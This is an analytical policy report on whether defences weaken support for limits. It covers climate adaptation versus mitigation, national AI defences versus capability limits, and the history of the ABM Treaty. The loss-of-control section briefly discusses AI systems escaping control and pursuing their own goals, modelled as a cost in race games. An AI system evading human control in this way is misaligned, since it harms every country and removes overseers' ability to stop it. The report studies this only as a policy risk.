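Participants also had to give away all 10 euros, so every extra euro for adaptation was a euro less for mitigation. Someone who now wanted more of both could have made the same choice as someone who had lost interest in mitigation. The texts also changed how dangerous climate change seemed, while the models describe what happens when a country becomes better protected.

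### Citizens who feel safer and governments that calculate

A survey that tells people about a sea wall gives them no actual protection. It can at most change how safe they think they are, and it may frighten them at the same time. If the two effects cancel out, the average answer stays the same even though some people are responding as the models predict.

The views of people who have already protected themselves are closer to what the models predict. Jia and colleagues cite research by Weber, who found that American farmers who had changed their crops or tillage because of climate change were less supportive of government action to limit it. Adapting may have made them feel safe, but farmers who dislike government intervention may also prefer to solve the problem themselves.

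A government's calculation also differs from a voter's. The government of a large country has reason to work out how other countries will respond to its policy, but a voter does not, because one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on world emissions. The government could decide that better flood defences justify a weaker emissions target even if voters' opinions had not changed. It could also keep a target because voters like it, even if the target no longer serves the country's narrow interest.

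The same problem arises with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,509 Americans and concludes that fears of weakening mitigation should not discourage research on the technology. Olaf Corry, commenting on the paper in an online discussion group, called this conclusion "a huge leap" because it treats public opinion as the key to whether governments cut emissions. His objection applies equally to adaptation. The surveys show that talking about sea walls turns few people against mitigation, but they do not show how building sea walls affects what governments do about emissions.

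### Why comparing countries settles little

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much governments change their emissions targets when their countries become better protected. Finus and colleagues found no estimates of how strongly countries respond to one another's climate policies.

A comparison of countries' spending on adaptation with the cuts they have pledged under the Paris Agreement would be hard to interpret, because rich countries can afford more of both and countries exposed to climate damage have reason to want more of both. The same problem arises with individuals. In two European samples of 616 and 309 people, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015), in *Hand in Hand*, found that those willing to cut emissions were also willing to prepare for climate change, for much the same reasons.

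*Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* (Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 27,910 people in nine countries on both kinds of policy. Data like these can show who supports each policy, but even a large sample cannot show whether getting more adaptation makes people want less mitigation.

The running two-country example shows how a correlation can mislead. Suppose climate damage is twice as costly for A as before and half as costly for B. The table measures each country's cut from the emissions level it would choose if it ignored climate damage.

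| Each country acting alone | Adaptation of A | Adaptation of B | Cut by A | Cut by B | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both can adapt | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 1.333 |
| Neither can adapt | 0 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.222 | 0.889 |

The ability to adapt halves A's emissions cut and raises total emissions by half. But when both countries can adapt, A adapts twice as much as B and also cuts twice as much, so someone comparing the two might conclude that adaptation encourages mitigation. A researcher could see the actual effect only by comparing A with itself under different conditions, or with an equally exposed country that could not adapt.

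A negative correlation could be just as misleading, because adaptation and mitigation appeal to different voters. In the United States, *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* finds that the preference between them depends on party, and that Democrats favour mitigation. In the German experiment, Green voters gave 65% of the money to mitigation, while voters for the far-right AfD gave 54% to adaptation. A change of government could therefore increase spending on sea walls and weaken the emissions target without either change causing the other.

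Both sides of the comparison are also hard to measure. A country can make its target look ambitious by choosing a base year with high emissions, and it may miss the target anyway. High spending on adaptation can mean a country is well protected or that it faces unusually severe danger. Controlling for income and exposure would help, but exposure estimates often already include a country's ability to protect itself, so controlling for them could remove part of the effect the researcher wants to find.

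### Adaptation finance and emissions targets

Good evidence is also lacking on whether countries that receive foreign money for adaptation weaken their emissions targets. Such funding might offer a better test, since it changes a country's protection without making the country much richer. Winkler's model predicts that recipients will emit more unless the funded project also makes emissions cuts cheaper.

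Donors are selective about recipients. They may favour very exposed countries, or governments that already cooperate on climate policy, and these countries might set different targets even without the money. Many developing countries also make part of their pledge conditional on foreign support. If a recipient sets a stricter target after aid arrives, it may be honouring that pledge, in which case the change is little evidence of how protection affects its own interest in mitigation.

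A better study would compare applicants that a climate fund narrowly approved with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar apart from the money, so a later difference in their targets or emissions would be stronger evidence that the money had an effect. Researchers would still need to separate pure adaptation projects, such as flood shelters, from projects that also supply clean energy. The results would mostly concern countries with low emissions and might not apply to large emitters.

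### Data that could separate the explanations

The effect on voters is the easiest to isolate. Researchers could survey people before and after a flood barrier opens near them, and compare them with people in similar towns whose barrier is delayed. If protection makes people care less about mitigation, support for emissions cuts should fall only in the towns where the barrier has opened. Survey experiments could also isolate the effect better by separately varying what respondents are told about how severe floods will become and how well their own town is protected. Most existing experiments change both impressions at once.

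Researchers could test whether governments respond to their own protection by following the same countries over time. Countries submit new pledges every five years under the Paris Agreement, so researchers could check whether pledges weaken more in countries that have finished major defences than in countries where similar projects ran late. Even a clear effect would not show that a government had built the defences to influence others, since ordinary flood protection also weakens the reason to cut emissions.

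Strategic over-building should leave more specific evidence. A government would spend more on protection than its own estimates of avoided damage justify, and would do so before other countries had settled their emissions targets. The excess spending would be mainly on large emitters' sea walls and other lasting, visible defences, and other countries would respond by cutting their emissions further.

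Few countries are large enough for this test. With only ten large emitters, a correlation between over-building and other countries' later cuts would have to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The effect may also be as small as the 8% in the running example, which uncertainty about future flood damage could easily hide. Cabinet papers and interviews with negotiators might therefore be more useful than statistics, since they could show whether officials considered other countries' reactions when deciding how high to build.

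## Whether the climate results carry over to national AI defences

Countries can respond to dangerous AI in much the same two ways as to climate change. They can agree to limit how capable AI systems become, or each can make itself less vulnerable. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likens measures that change which AI capabilities exist, and who can use them, to climate mitigation. It uses "adaptation" for measures that take those capabilities as given and reduce the harm they do.

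Adaptation can take the form of avoidance, defence or remedy. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company can hide its employees' contact details from criminals (avoidance), train employees to recognise fraudulent messages (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that stolen data is worth less (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to limits, but they use the word in its everyday sense, so it remains unclear whether more of one leads to less of the other. No published game-theoretic model seems to include both national AI defences and an international capability limit. Any judgement about whether the climate results carry over therefore has to combine the climate models with models of AI races, which mostly leave out defences.

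### The emissions game with AI in it

In the emissions game, let e_i stand for how far country i advances AI capabilities, E for the total and a_i for the country's AI defences. Most of the benefit of an advance goes to the country that makes it. Some of the harm crosses borders, because criminals can misuse or steal the systems and developers may lose control of them. If defences lower the harm from further advances, they give the country an incentive to advance faster, just as a sea wall gives a country an incentive to emit more.

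AI fits the two-country examples better than climate change does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) justifies its two-state model by the concentration of computing power and talent. The number of countries matters because, in the climate models, building protection early had almost no strategic effect in a world of many small countries.

Adding up the countries' advances is harder to justify. Unlike climate damage, which depends on total emissions, the danger from AI may depend mainly on the most capable system anywhere. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes this in a model of two competing firms. Restraint by the trailing firm then has no direct effect on the danger, and restraint by the leader helps only until the other firm catches up. A rival could therefore completely undo a unilateral limit, which cannot happen in the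 basic emissions game.

### When defences would weaken support for limits

A defence weakens a government's interest in a limit only if it reduces a harm that the limit addresses. Better security for hospital computers, for example, gives a country no reason to oppose a limit meant to prevent loss of control. But a single limit may address several harms, and a defence against one of them then removes part of the case for the limit.

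The defence must also make further restraint less valuable, which corresponds to a negative D_Ea in the climate models. A defence that works only against weaker AI can make further restraint more valuable. If a country's networks can withstand today's systems but not next year's, the country has a great deal to lose from next year's, like a town whose sea wall is about to overflow.

A government can become less interested in limiting AI development as soon as it expects to be well protected, even before its defences are built. The defences have to exist before negotiations only if they are to improve the country's bargaining position or commit it to advancing faster. Most AI defences would be a weaker commitment than a sea wall because they are easier to undo.

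The last condition is that a defence mainly protects the country that builds it. The table shows the results of the running two-country example when one country's defence also affects the other. The figures are this report's own calculations.

| Effect of one unit of defence on the other country | Total capability growth if both build | Payoff per country | Gain per country from full cooperation | Payoffs of A and B if only A can build |
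|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds half a unit to its exposure | 1.2 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.644, −0.333 |
| None | 1.333 | 0.444 | 0.056 | 0.592, 0.020 |
| Protects it equally | 1.5 | 0.688 | 0.027 | 0.444, 0.667 |

Defences that protect both countries weaken the case for a limit the most, but they do so by making the world safer. If defences instead push harm onto the other country, both end up worse off than the 0.25 they would get with no defences, which strengthens their shared interest in an agreement. Support for limits can therefore fall whether or not a defence is private, but who suffers if the limit fails depends on whether it is. The most harmful case is one in which a leading country is safe and another is exposed.

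### AI-enabled cyberattacks

AI can help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software, but national defences can do a lot against such attacks. Bernardi and colleagues list AI tools that find and repair weaknesses, networks for sharing information about attacks, backup power for hospitals, and rehearsed plans for restarting the electricity grid.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a historical reason for optimism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software faults on a scale no human could match. These tools mostly ended up helping defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies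 are still poorly defended.

Some of these defences are private, such as a backup generator that protects one hospital, but a patch for a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, including people in countries that paid nothing towards it. In the table's last row, A pays for a shared defence like this, and B gains more from it than A does. However, a patch protects only those who keep their software up to date, and publishing it can show attackers where everyone else is vulnerable.

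Private defences may also divert attacks. A gang that wants ransom money can move from a well-defended hospital to a badly defended one abroad, but a hostile government that wants to disable a particular country's grid cannot switch targets. In Shogren and Crocker's theory of protection that passes harm on to others, defenders over-invest when attacks can be diverted. The theory does not establish how often attackers using AI would switch targets, which is an empirical question.

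Of the three harms, cyberattack comes closest to meeting the conditions for erosion. A rich country can protect its most important systems without protecting anyone else's, and may then see little reason to slow AI down to prevent cyberattacks.

### AI-assisted biological attacks

AI could help someone without much training make a dangerous pathogen. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those stages, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, adds disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens.

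These measures differ in whom they protect. A stockpile of masks protects the country that owns it. Knowing how to make a vaccine can help everyone, but the first doses are scarce, and a government will probably keep them for its own people. Vaccinating one population can also slow a disease's spread to others.

How well screening works depends on what other countries do. If only some countries require it, an attacker can order from a company in a country that does not. In this case, diverting the attacker elsewhere may not protect the country that introduced screening, because a pathogen made abroad can still reach it. A government that understood this would want an international screening rule, though that rule would not limit AI.

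Countries are therefore likely to be less able to protect themselves against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further, predicting that biological weapons will be very difficult to defend against. Even a country that could contain an outbreak would still face deaths, closed borders and lost trade, so it would keep more of its incentive to prevent one than it would with cyberattacks.

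### Loss of control over an AI system

A developer loses control if its AI system pursues goals of its own and people cannot stop it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that countries restrict automation in high-stakes decisions, require human approval, audit AI decisions and remove harmful systems from positions of power. These rules could keep a country from gradually handing its institutions over to AI. They would offer much less protection from a highly capable system that escaped from a laboratory abroad.

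Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a harm to every country, whoever causes it. In their model, two states can race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C if control is lost, so W is the advantage of winning and C is the cost of losing control. Pausing means developing with maximum safety, so one state still wins eventually. Neither state wants to break a mutual pause if

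C ≥ W·q·(1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ))/(1 − s) − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both pause, s is the probability that a racing winner keeps control, and σ measures how uncertain the race is.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and the other parameters have the paper's values of s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. By this report's calculation, a mutual pause then requires the cost C to be at least 1.59. Governments that both put C at 2 can sustain a pause, but if defences lowered their estimate by a quarter, to 1.5, both would race.

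One protected country would be enough to end the pause. If A's estimate fell to 1.5 and B's stayed the same, A would race. B would then race too, because pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is at least 8.9.

Real defences against loss of control probably could not reduce the harm to a single country by that much. But governments act on what they believe, as Roussel and colleagues stress, and a government that wrongly thought itself protected would behave the same way. The model's numbers are illustrative, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

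### Defences as an argument against restrictions

Some writers already recommend defences over restrictions. Toner, an AI policy researcher, responds to a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding trained models and building in safeguards. She accepts their main premises that enough people are willing to attempt a massively harmful attack, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. If these premises are right, waiting for defences to mature could be disastrous.

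Toner objects that access to a fixed level of capability soon becomes impossible to control. The first system able to do something dangerous may need a world-class computing cluster, but within a couple of years a similar one can often run on a good home computer. Controls would have to keep expanding to cover more people and become more intrusive. She would instead use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls the "adaptation buffer", to build defences. Temporary restrictions can lengthen this buffer.

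Kapoor and Narayanan make a stronger case against restrictions. They argue that models anyone can download are at most months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly. Restrictions also depend on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made training cheaper could defeat them. Good defences would still help after such a discovery. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures based on fears of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse.

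None of this is the erosion that the climate models predict. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan turn to defences mainly because they expect restrictions to fail, not because defences have made restrictions less valuable. Toner also says that her argument does not cover limits on the most advanced systems or the risk of AI takeover. She considers controls on advanced chips more realistic for limiting those systems, and she doubts that adaptation would work against a takeover.

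The promise of defences could erode support for limits even if the defences prove ineffective. Kapoor and Narayanan call American governments' record on building resilience underwhelming. If a government rejects limits because it expects to build resilience, and then fails to build it, the country ends up with neither. This failure would be harder to notice than a missing sea wall, because a weak cyberdefence may look adequate until someone attacks it.

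### Defences that need frontier AI

Building a dike produces little carbon dioxide, but building an AI defence may require more capable AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders use the most advanced systems to find and repair software weaknesses before less advanced, widely available systems can exploit them. A limit on capabilities could then make defence harder, so a government might oppose it to stay protected. The forum post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes this argument and warns against slowing defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up offensive ones.

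The same research can help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a tool for finding software weaknesses can be used both to repair and to exploit them. Building a sea wall does not make the sea rise, but a country that builds this kind of AI defence directly increases the danger to others, in addition to any effect on its own willingness to accept limits.

How much a limit would weaken defenders depends on what it covers. Defenders have an advantage because their systems are better than the attackers', so a limit that held back both would leave that advantage intact. If only the most advanced developers stopped, widely available models would gradually catch up and defenders would lose their lead. After that, however, attackers would gain no new capabilities from the frontier, and defenders could keep fixing known weaknesses.

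Many defences do not need frontier AI. Hospitals can install generators, governments can stockpile masks, and companies can replace old software using existing tools. These measures are the closest counterparts to ordinary climate adaptation, and a capability limit would not prevent them.

### Racing for advantage

Besides free-riding on one another's restraint, AI developers may want to get ahead of one another. This gives them a reason to advance even if further progress doesn't benefit the group. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of such a race in 2016. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor in the model can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, which encourages the others to do the same.

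*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates racing from free-riding in a model of three laboratories. In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and run a 4.1% risk.

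Gan then removes the two causes one at a time. Removing the contest for commercial leadership first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk, but this share depends on the order. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into capability research, so the contest's large share of the gap partly reflects that choice.

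In the running example, rivalry raises both the value of a limit and the gain from breaking it. Suppose each country also gains half of any lead it has over the other and loses half of any deficit. With defences available to both, the total advance rises from 1.333 to 1.667, although neither gets ahead. The gain per country from full cooperation roughly quadruples, from 0.056 to 0.222, and so does the gain from breaking an agreement, from 0.05 to 0.2.

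Defences also reduce the value of a limit by a smaller proportion when countries are rivals. In the example without rivalry, the ability to build defences cuts the gain from cooperation by a third. With rivalry it cuts the gain by only 13%, because a limit would still spare the two countries a pointless race. So the climate models may exaggerate how much defences would weaken the case for AI limits, at least where governments recognise that they are racing.

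Governments that see they are falling behind may not respond calmly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people take more risks when they are losing. Defences against accidents would not reassure such a government, because it worries about what its rival will do with the lead.

### How defences could make limits easier to accept

A defence against a rival's AI could reassure such a government. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it would lower W, the advantage of winning the race, because losing would do less harm. If W fell from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause would require C, the harm from losing control, to be only 0.81 instead of 1.59. This effect is strong enough to offset the erosion described earlier. If defences lowered C from 2 to 1.5, a 5% fall in W would be enough to make the pause stable again.

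The same reasoning applies to cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting adds least to a country's chance of winning the race. If a few months of secret progress would let a country disable its rival's power grid, the rival needs almost perfect monitoring before it can agree to stop. A rival whose grid could withstand the attack could tolerate some uncertainty.

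*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development and monitor each other. They can sustain the pause as long as deterring a secret advance costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up more quickly as time passes. In Gan's example, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. In month 18.9, that time falls below 6.89 months, monitoring becomes too expensive, and the agreement can no longer hold.

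This model does not include national defences. They could shorten the agreement by making catastrophe less harmful, which would reduce the gain from cooperating, but they could also lengthen it by making a secret lead less useful, which would reduce the monitoring needed. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, while safety research that both countries carry out and verify extends it to month 25.5.

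The two effects also appear in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where disaster becomes possible once capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. The threshold can represent progress in making AI controllable or how well institutions are prepared. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low and slow down to the rate at which the threshold rises when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

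Suppose that racing lets both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and that the threshold rises half as fast as the firms can advance. Keeping to the threshold then lowers their growth by 10 percentage points, which is worthwhile if racing carries a constant disaster risk of at least 10% a year. A defence that cut the risk from 12% to 6% would make racing more profitable than restraint. If preparations instead made the threshold rise three-quarters as fast as the firms can advance, restraint would lower growth by only 5 points and would be worthwhile even at a risk of 6%. Whether defences encourage racing in this model thus depends on whether they only reduce the risk of disaster or let developers advance without it.

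Some defences would weaken an agreement by protecting a country that breaks it, a worry that missile defence has also raised. Fudenberg and Koh note proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging each other's data centres. That threat works only while the data centres are vulnerable, so a country that made its own impossible to sabotage could break the agreement more safely, even if it had hardened them only to keep out criminals.

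Governments would also have to believe that each other's defences were purely defensive. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that stop developing a dangerous technology only if they trust each other's rationality enough. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. A country that strengthened its defences in secret could make a rival suspect that it was preparing to race. Shared patches and jointly developed vaccines would be less likely to raise this suspicion, because they protect the rival too.

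## Evidence from missile defence treaties and from AI policy so far

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, is the closest historical case of an international limit on national defences. It restricted the interceptors that shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. In the climate models' terms, it was close to an adaptation-only treaty, because each country agreed to protect itself less than it could have.

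### Why two rivals agreed to stay exposed

The United States and the Soviet Union were both building missile defences in the late 1960s. President Richard Nixon wanted his system, Safeguard, to protect missile fields and the capital, and to offer some cover against China's first few long-range missiles. According to CISSM (2020), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, his administration also began putting several warheads on each of its own missiles, partly to be sure of overwhelming the Soviet defences. The Soviet Union kept adding missiles to overcome the American defences.

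Each country relied on deterrence. It could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither had a reason to start a war. A defence on one side weakens the deterrent on the other. Suppose that a country wants to be sure that 200 of its warheads would reach their targets. If its rival has no defence, 200 are enough, and the country can accept a treaty that caps each side at 200. If it fears that interceptors would stop half of them, it needs 400 and will refuse the cap. And if the interceptors turn out to stop only a tenth, 360 of the 400 would land, so the defended country would suffer a heavier attack than if it had built nothing. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

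Free-riding works differently with missiles than in the climate models, where a protected country loses interest in limiting emissions because it has less to fear from the harm. With missiles, the protected country's rival refuses the limit, because the defence has taken away part of its deterrent. The rival also builds more weapons in response, whereas in the climate models a sea wall in one country leads the other to emit less when there is leakage.

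In the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, the two governments followed the deterrence argument, calling limits on defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". They agreed not to defend their whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. As a result, according to the summary in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, neither country challenged the ability of the other's retaliatory missiles to get through.

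The two governments also signed an Interim Agreement, which capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. In a letter to Nixon, the US Department of State (1972) explained that this agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did. Together, the two agreements resembled a complete treaty, with the limit on weapons conditional on the limit on defences.

In the climate models, one weakness of a treaty on adaptation is that members can strengthen their defences later. The ABM Treaty addressed a similar problem by banning even a "base" for a nationwide missile defence. The Department of State gave the example of large radars that could later guide interceptors. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be of little use for defending the interior. The treaty also banned interceptors at sea, in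 the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each country monitored the other with satellites and other means of surveillance, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

These restrictions forced the United States to abandon a defence site already under construction in Montana. However, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration had several purposes in negotiating the treaty, so the decision to sign it is weak evidence that American leaders fully accepted the reasoning in the preamble.

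### Nuclear limits after the American withdrawal

In the late 1990s, the United States planned a national missile defence that would have broken the ABM Treaty. President Bill Clinton's administration tried to persuade Russia to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002), Russia claimed that the whole framework of offensive arms control depended on the treaty's limits on missile defence.

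President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, said that the treaty made it harder for his government to protect Americans against missiles fired by terrorists or "rogue states". He also repeated a pledge to cut the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads.

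Russia still agreed to cuts after the United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which could already get through missile defences. He proposed a binding limit of 1,500 to 2,200 warheads for each country. The two presidents signed a new arms reduction treaty in May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. In *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2002) said the new treaty would bring both arsenals to their lowest levels in decades.

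The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, judged this more symbolic than substantive because START II had never taken effect. But it was unlikely to take effect partly because Russia had made it conditional on the ABM Treaty two years earlier. This is probably the best evidence that a dispute over defences helped to block a limit on weapons. The dispute was already holding up START II before the United States had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty or built the defence.

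The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for nuclear limits, suggested that Russia reacted mildly in 2002 partly because it did not expect a national missile defence soon. Russia's large arsenal also mattered. If 100 interceptors each stopped one warhead, they would stop 5% of an attack with 2,000 warheads but half of an attack with 200. The same defence is therefore a much greater worry to a country with few weapons.

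| Period | Limits on defences | Limits on American and Russian weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | None | None |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Interim Agreement caps missile launchers |
| 1991–2002 | ABM Treaty | START I, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994; START II, signed in 1993 but never in force |
| 2002–2011 | None | START I until 2009; the 2002 treaty from 2003 |
| 2011–February 2026 | None | New START, with at most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each |
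| Since February 2026 | None | None |

The two countries kept limits on their offensive weapons for more than 23 years after the ABM Treaty ended, without any limit on defences, so the preamble's reasoning cannot fully explain when such limits are possible. It might still explain why some of them were weak. For example, Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes that the 2002 treaty had fewer provisions for monitoring and verification than START I.

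### Did defences cause the arms build-ups?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, argues that American missile defences have never started an arms race, and that American restraint has never led opponents to stop building weapons. It cites the strategist Colin Gray, who saw arms races as "an expression of political conflict" rather than a mechanical exchange of action and reaction.

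The record after 1972 gives this view some support, since both countries kept adding warheads even though the treaty had removed one reason to. But the Interim Agreement capped only launchers, so both countries could still put more warheads on each missile. The build-up is good evidence that countries expand their arsenals for reasons other than defences, but weaker evidence that defences make no difference, because arsenals might have grown faster without the treaty. A rival's defences were part of the motive in at least one case, the American decision in the Nixon years to deploy multiple warheads.

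Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, attribute more influence to defences. They argue that the American withdrawal gave Russia and China a strong incentive to develop weapons that could evade interceptors. They cite Putin's 2018 announcement of new delivery systems, which he presented as a direct response to the withdrawal.

Putin's explanation is hard to assess. A government that wants new weapons has good reason to blame its rival for them, and in 2001 he had said that the withdrawal posed no threat. But the United States had since deployed interceptors, and designing a missile takes years, so Russia may have been planning for the defences it expected later.

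### Missile defence and nuclear limits in 2026

New START expired in February 2026, and the United States is again planning a defence against all kinds of missile. President Donald Trump ordered this system, the Golden Dome, in January 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that fulfilling the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The general in charge estimated that his own programme would cost $185 billion over ten years.

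The gap may partly reflect a difference in ambition. The general said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would combine existing systems to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, relies on technology still in development. The Pentagon is also running a competition to design space-based interceptors, which the ABM Treaty would have banned. Flight tests will begin in 2027.

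Lamb and Grego expect no effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future, but they expect the attempt to build one to do harm, because other countries respond to what a defence might one day do as well as what it does now. A programme with a huge budget that aims to stop every missile gives them reason to assume the worst, as in the example where a country built 400 warheads to beat a defence that stopped only a tenth of them.

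Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Putin offered to keep respecting New START's central limits while Russia and the United States negotiated a new agreement, and that Trump turned this down. If the Golden Dome were already undermining nuclear limits by threatening Russia's deterrent, Russia should have been the one to reject them. The protected country's refusal looks more like the erosion in the climate models.

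But the United States does not yet have the protection, and its leaders gave other reasons. Tandon (2026) reported in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* that Trump called New START badly negotiated and said it was "being grossly violated". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said arms control was impossible without China. Russia risked little by making a temporary offer, since the first stage of the Golden Dome was two years away and its main purpose was something else.

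China has at least 600 warheads, far fewer than Russia or the United States, and has been adding about 100 a year. China said it was staying out of disarmament talks because its arsenal is on a completely different scale from theirs, although a country with fewer warheads might be expected to object most to American interceptors. Its refusal to negotiate is therefore poor evidence that missile defence is part of the reason its arsenal is growing, though it could be.

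Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kimball considers this inadequate, and notes that the same three countries, with France and Britain, have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. In December there were still no negotiations on a successor to New START.

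### What governments have agreed about AI

An AI agreement could run into the same difficulty as the ABM Treaty did in 2001. Bush left the treaty because an agreement with Russia blocked defences against others, not because defences had made him indifferent to Russian missiles. A US-China limit on AI capabilities might likewise hold back tools for defending against criminals, and a president who wanted those tools could give nearly the same reason for withdrawing.

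No government has yet had to make that choice, because the main American and US–China agreements of 2026 do not cap AI capabilities. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine the most advanced models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring links the order to these models' cybersecurity risks in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

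On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, it is voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
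- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports.

These promises are neither national defences nor capability limits. They may stop a company's model from breaking into a hospital's computers, but they do nothing to help the hospital withstand an attack by somebody else's model. A company can keep all four promises while making its models as capable as it likes. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but such a law would require audits and would not limit capabilities.

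Crowell & Moring see the accord as a move away from the June order and towards what Trump called "self-policing". Both schemes are voluntary, so the change was smaller than that suggests. For better defences to have caused the change, officials would have had to become much more confident about cybersecurity within about three months. The administration's stated preferences are a simpler explanation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, JD Vance, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. When Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October to coordinate federal policy, he said the aim was for America to continue to lead the world. A government could have that motive for racing whether or not its defences were good.

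The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in the same week as the accord. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence". Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

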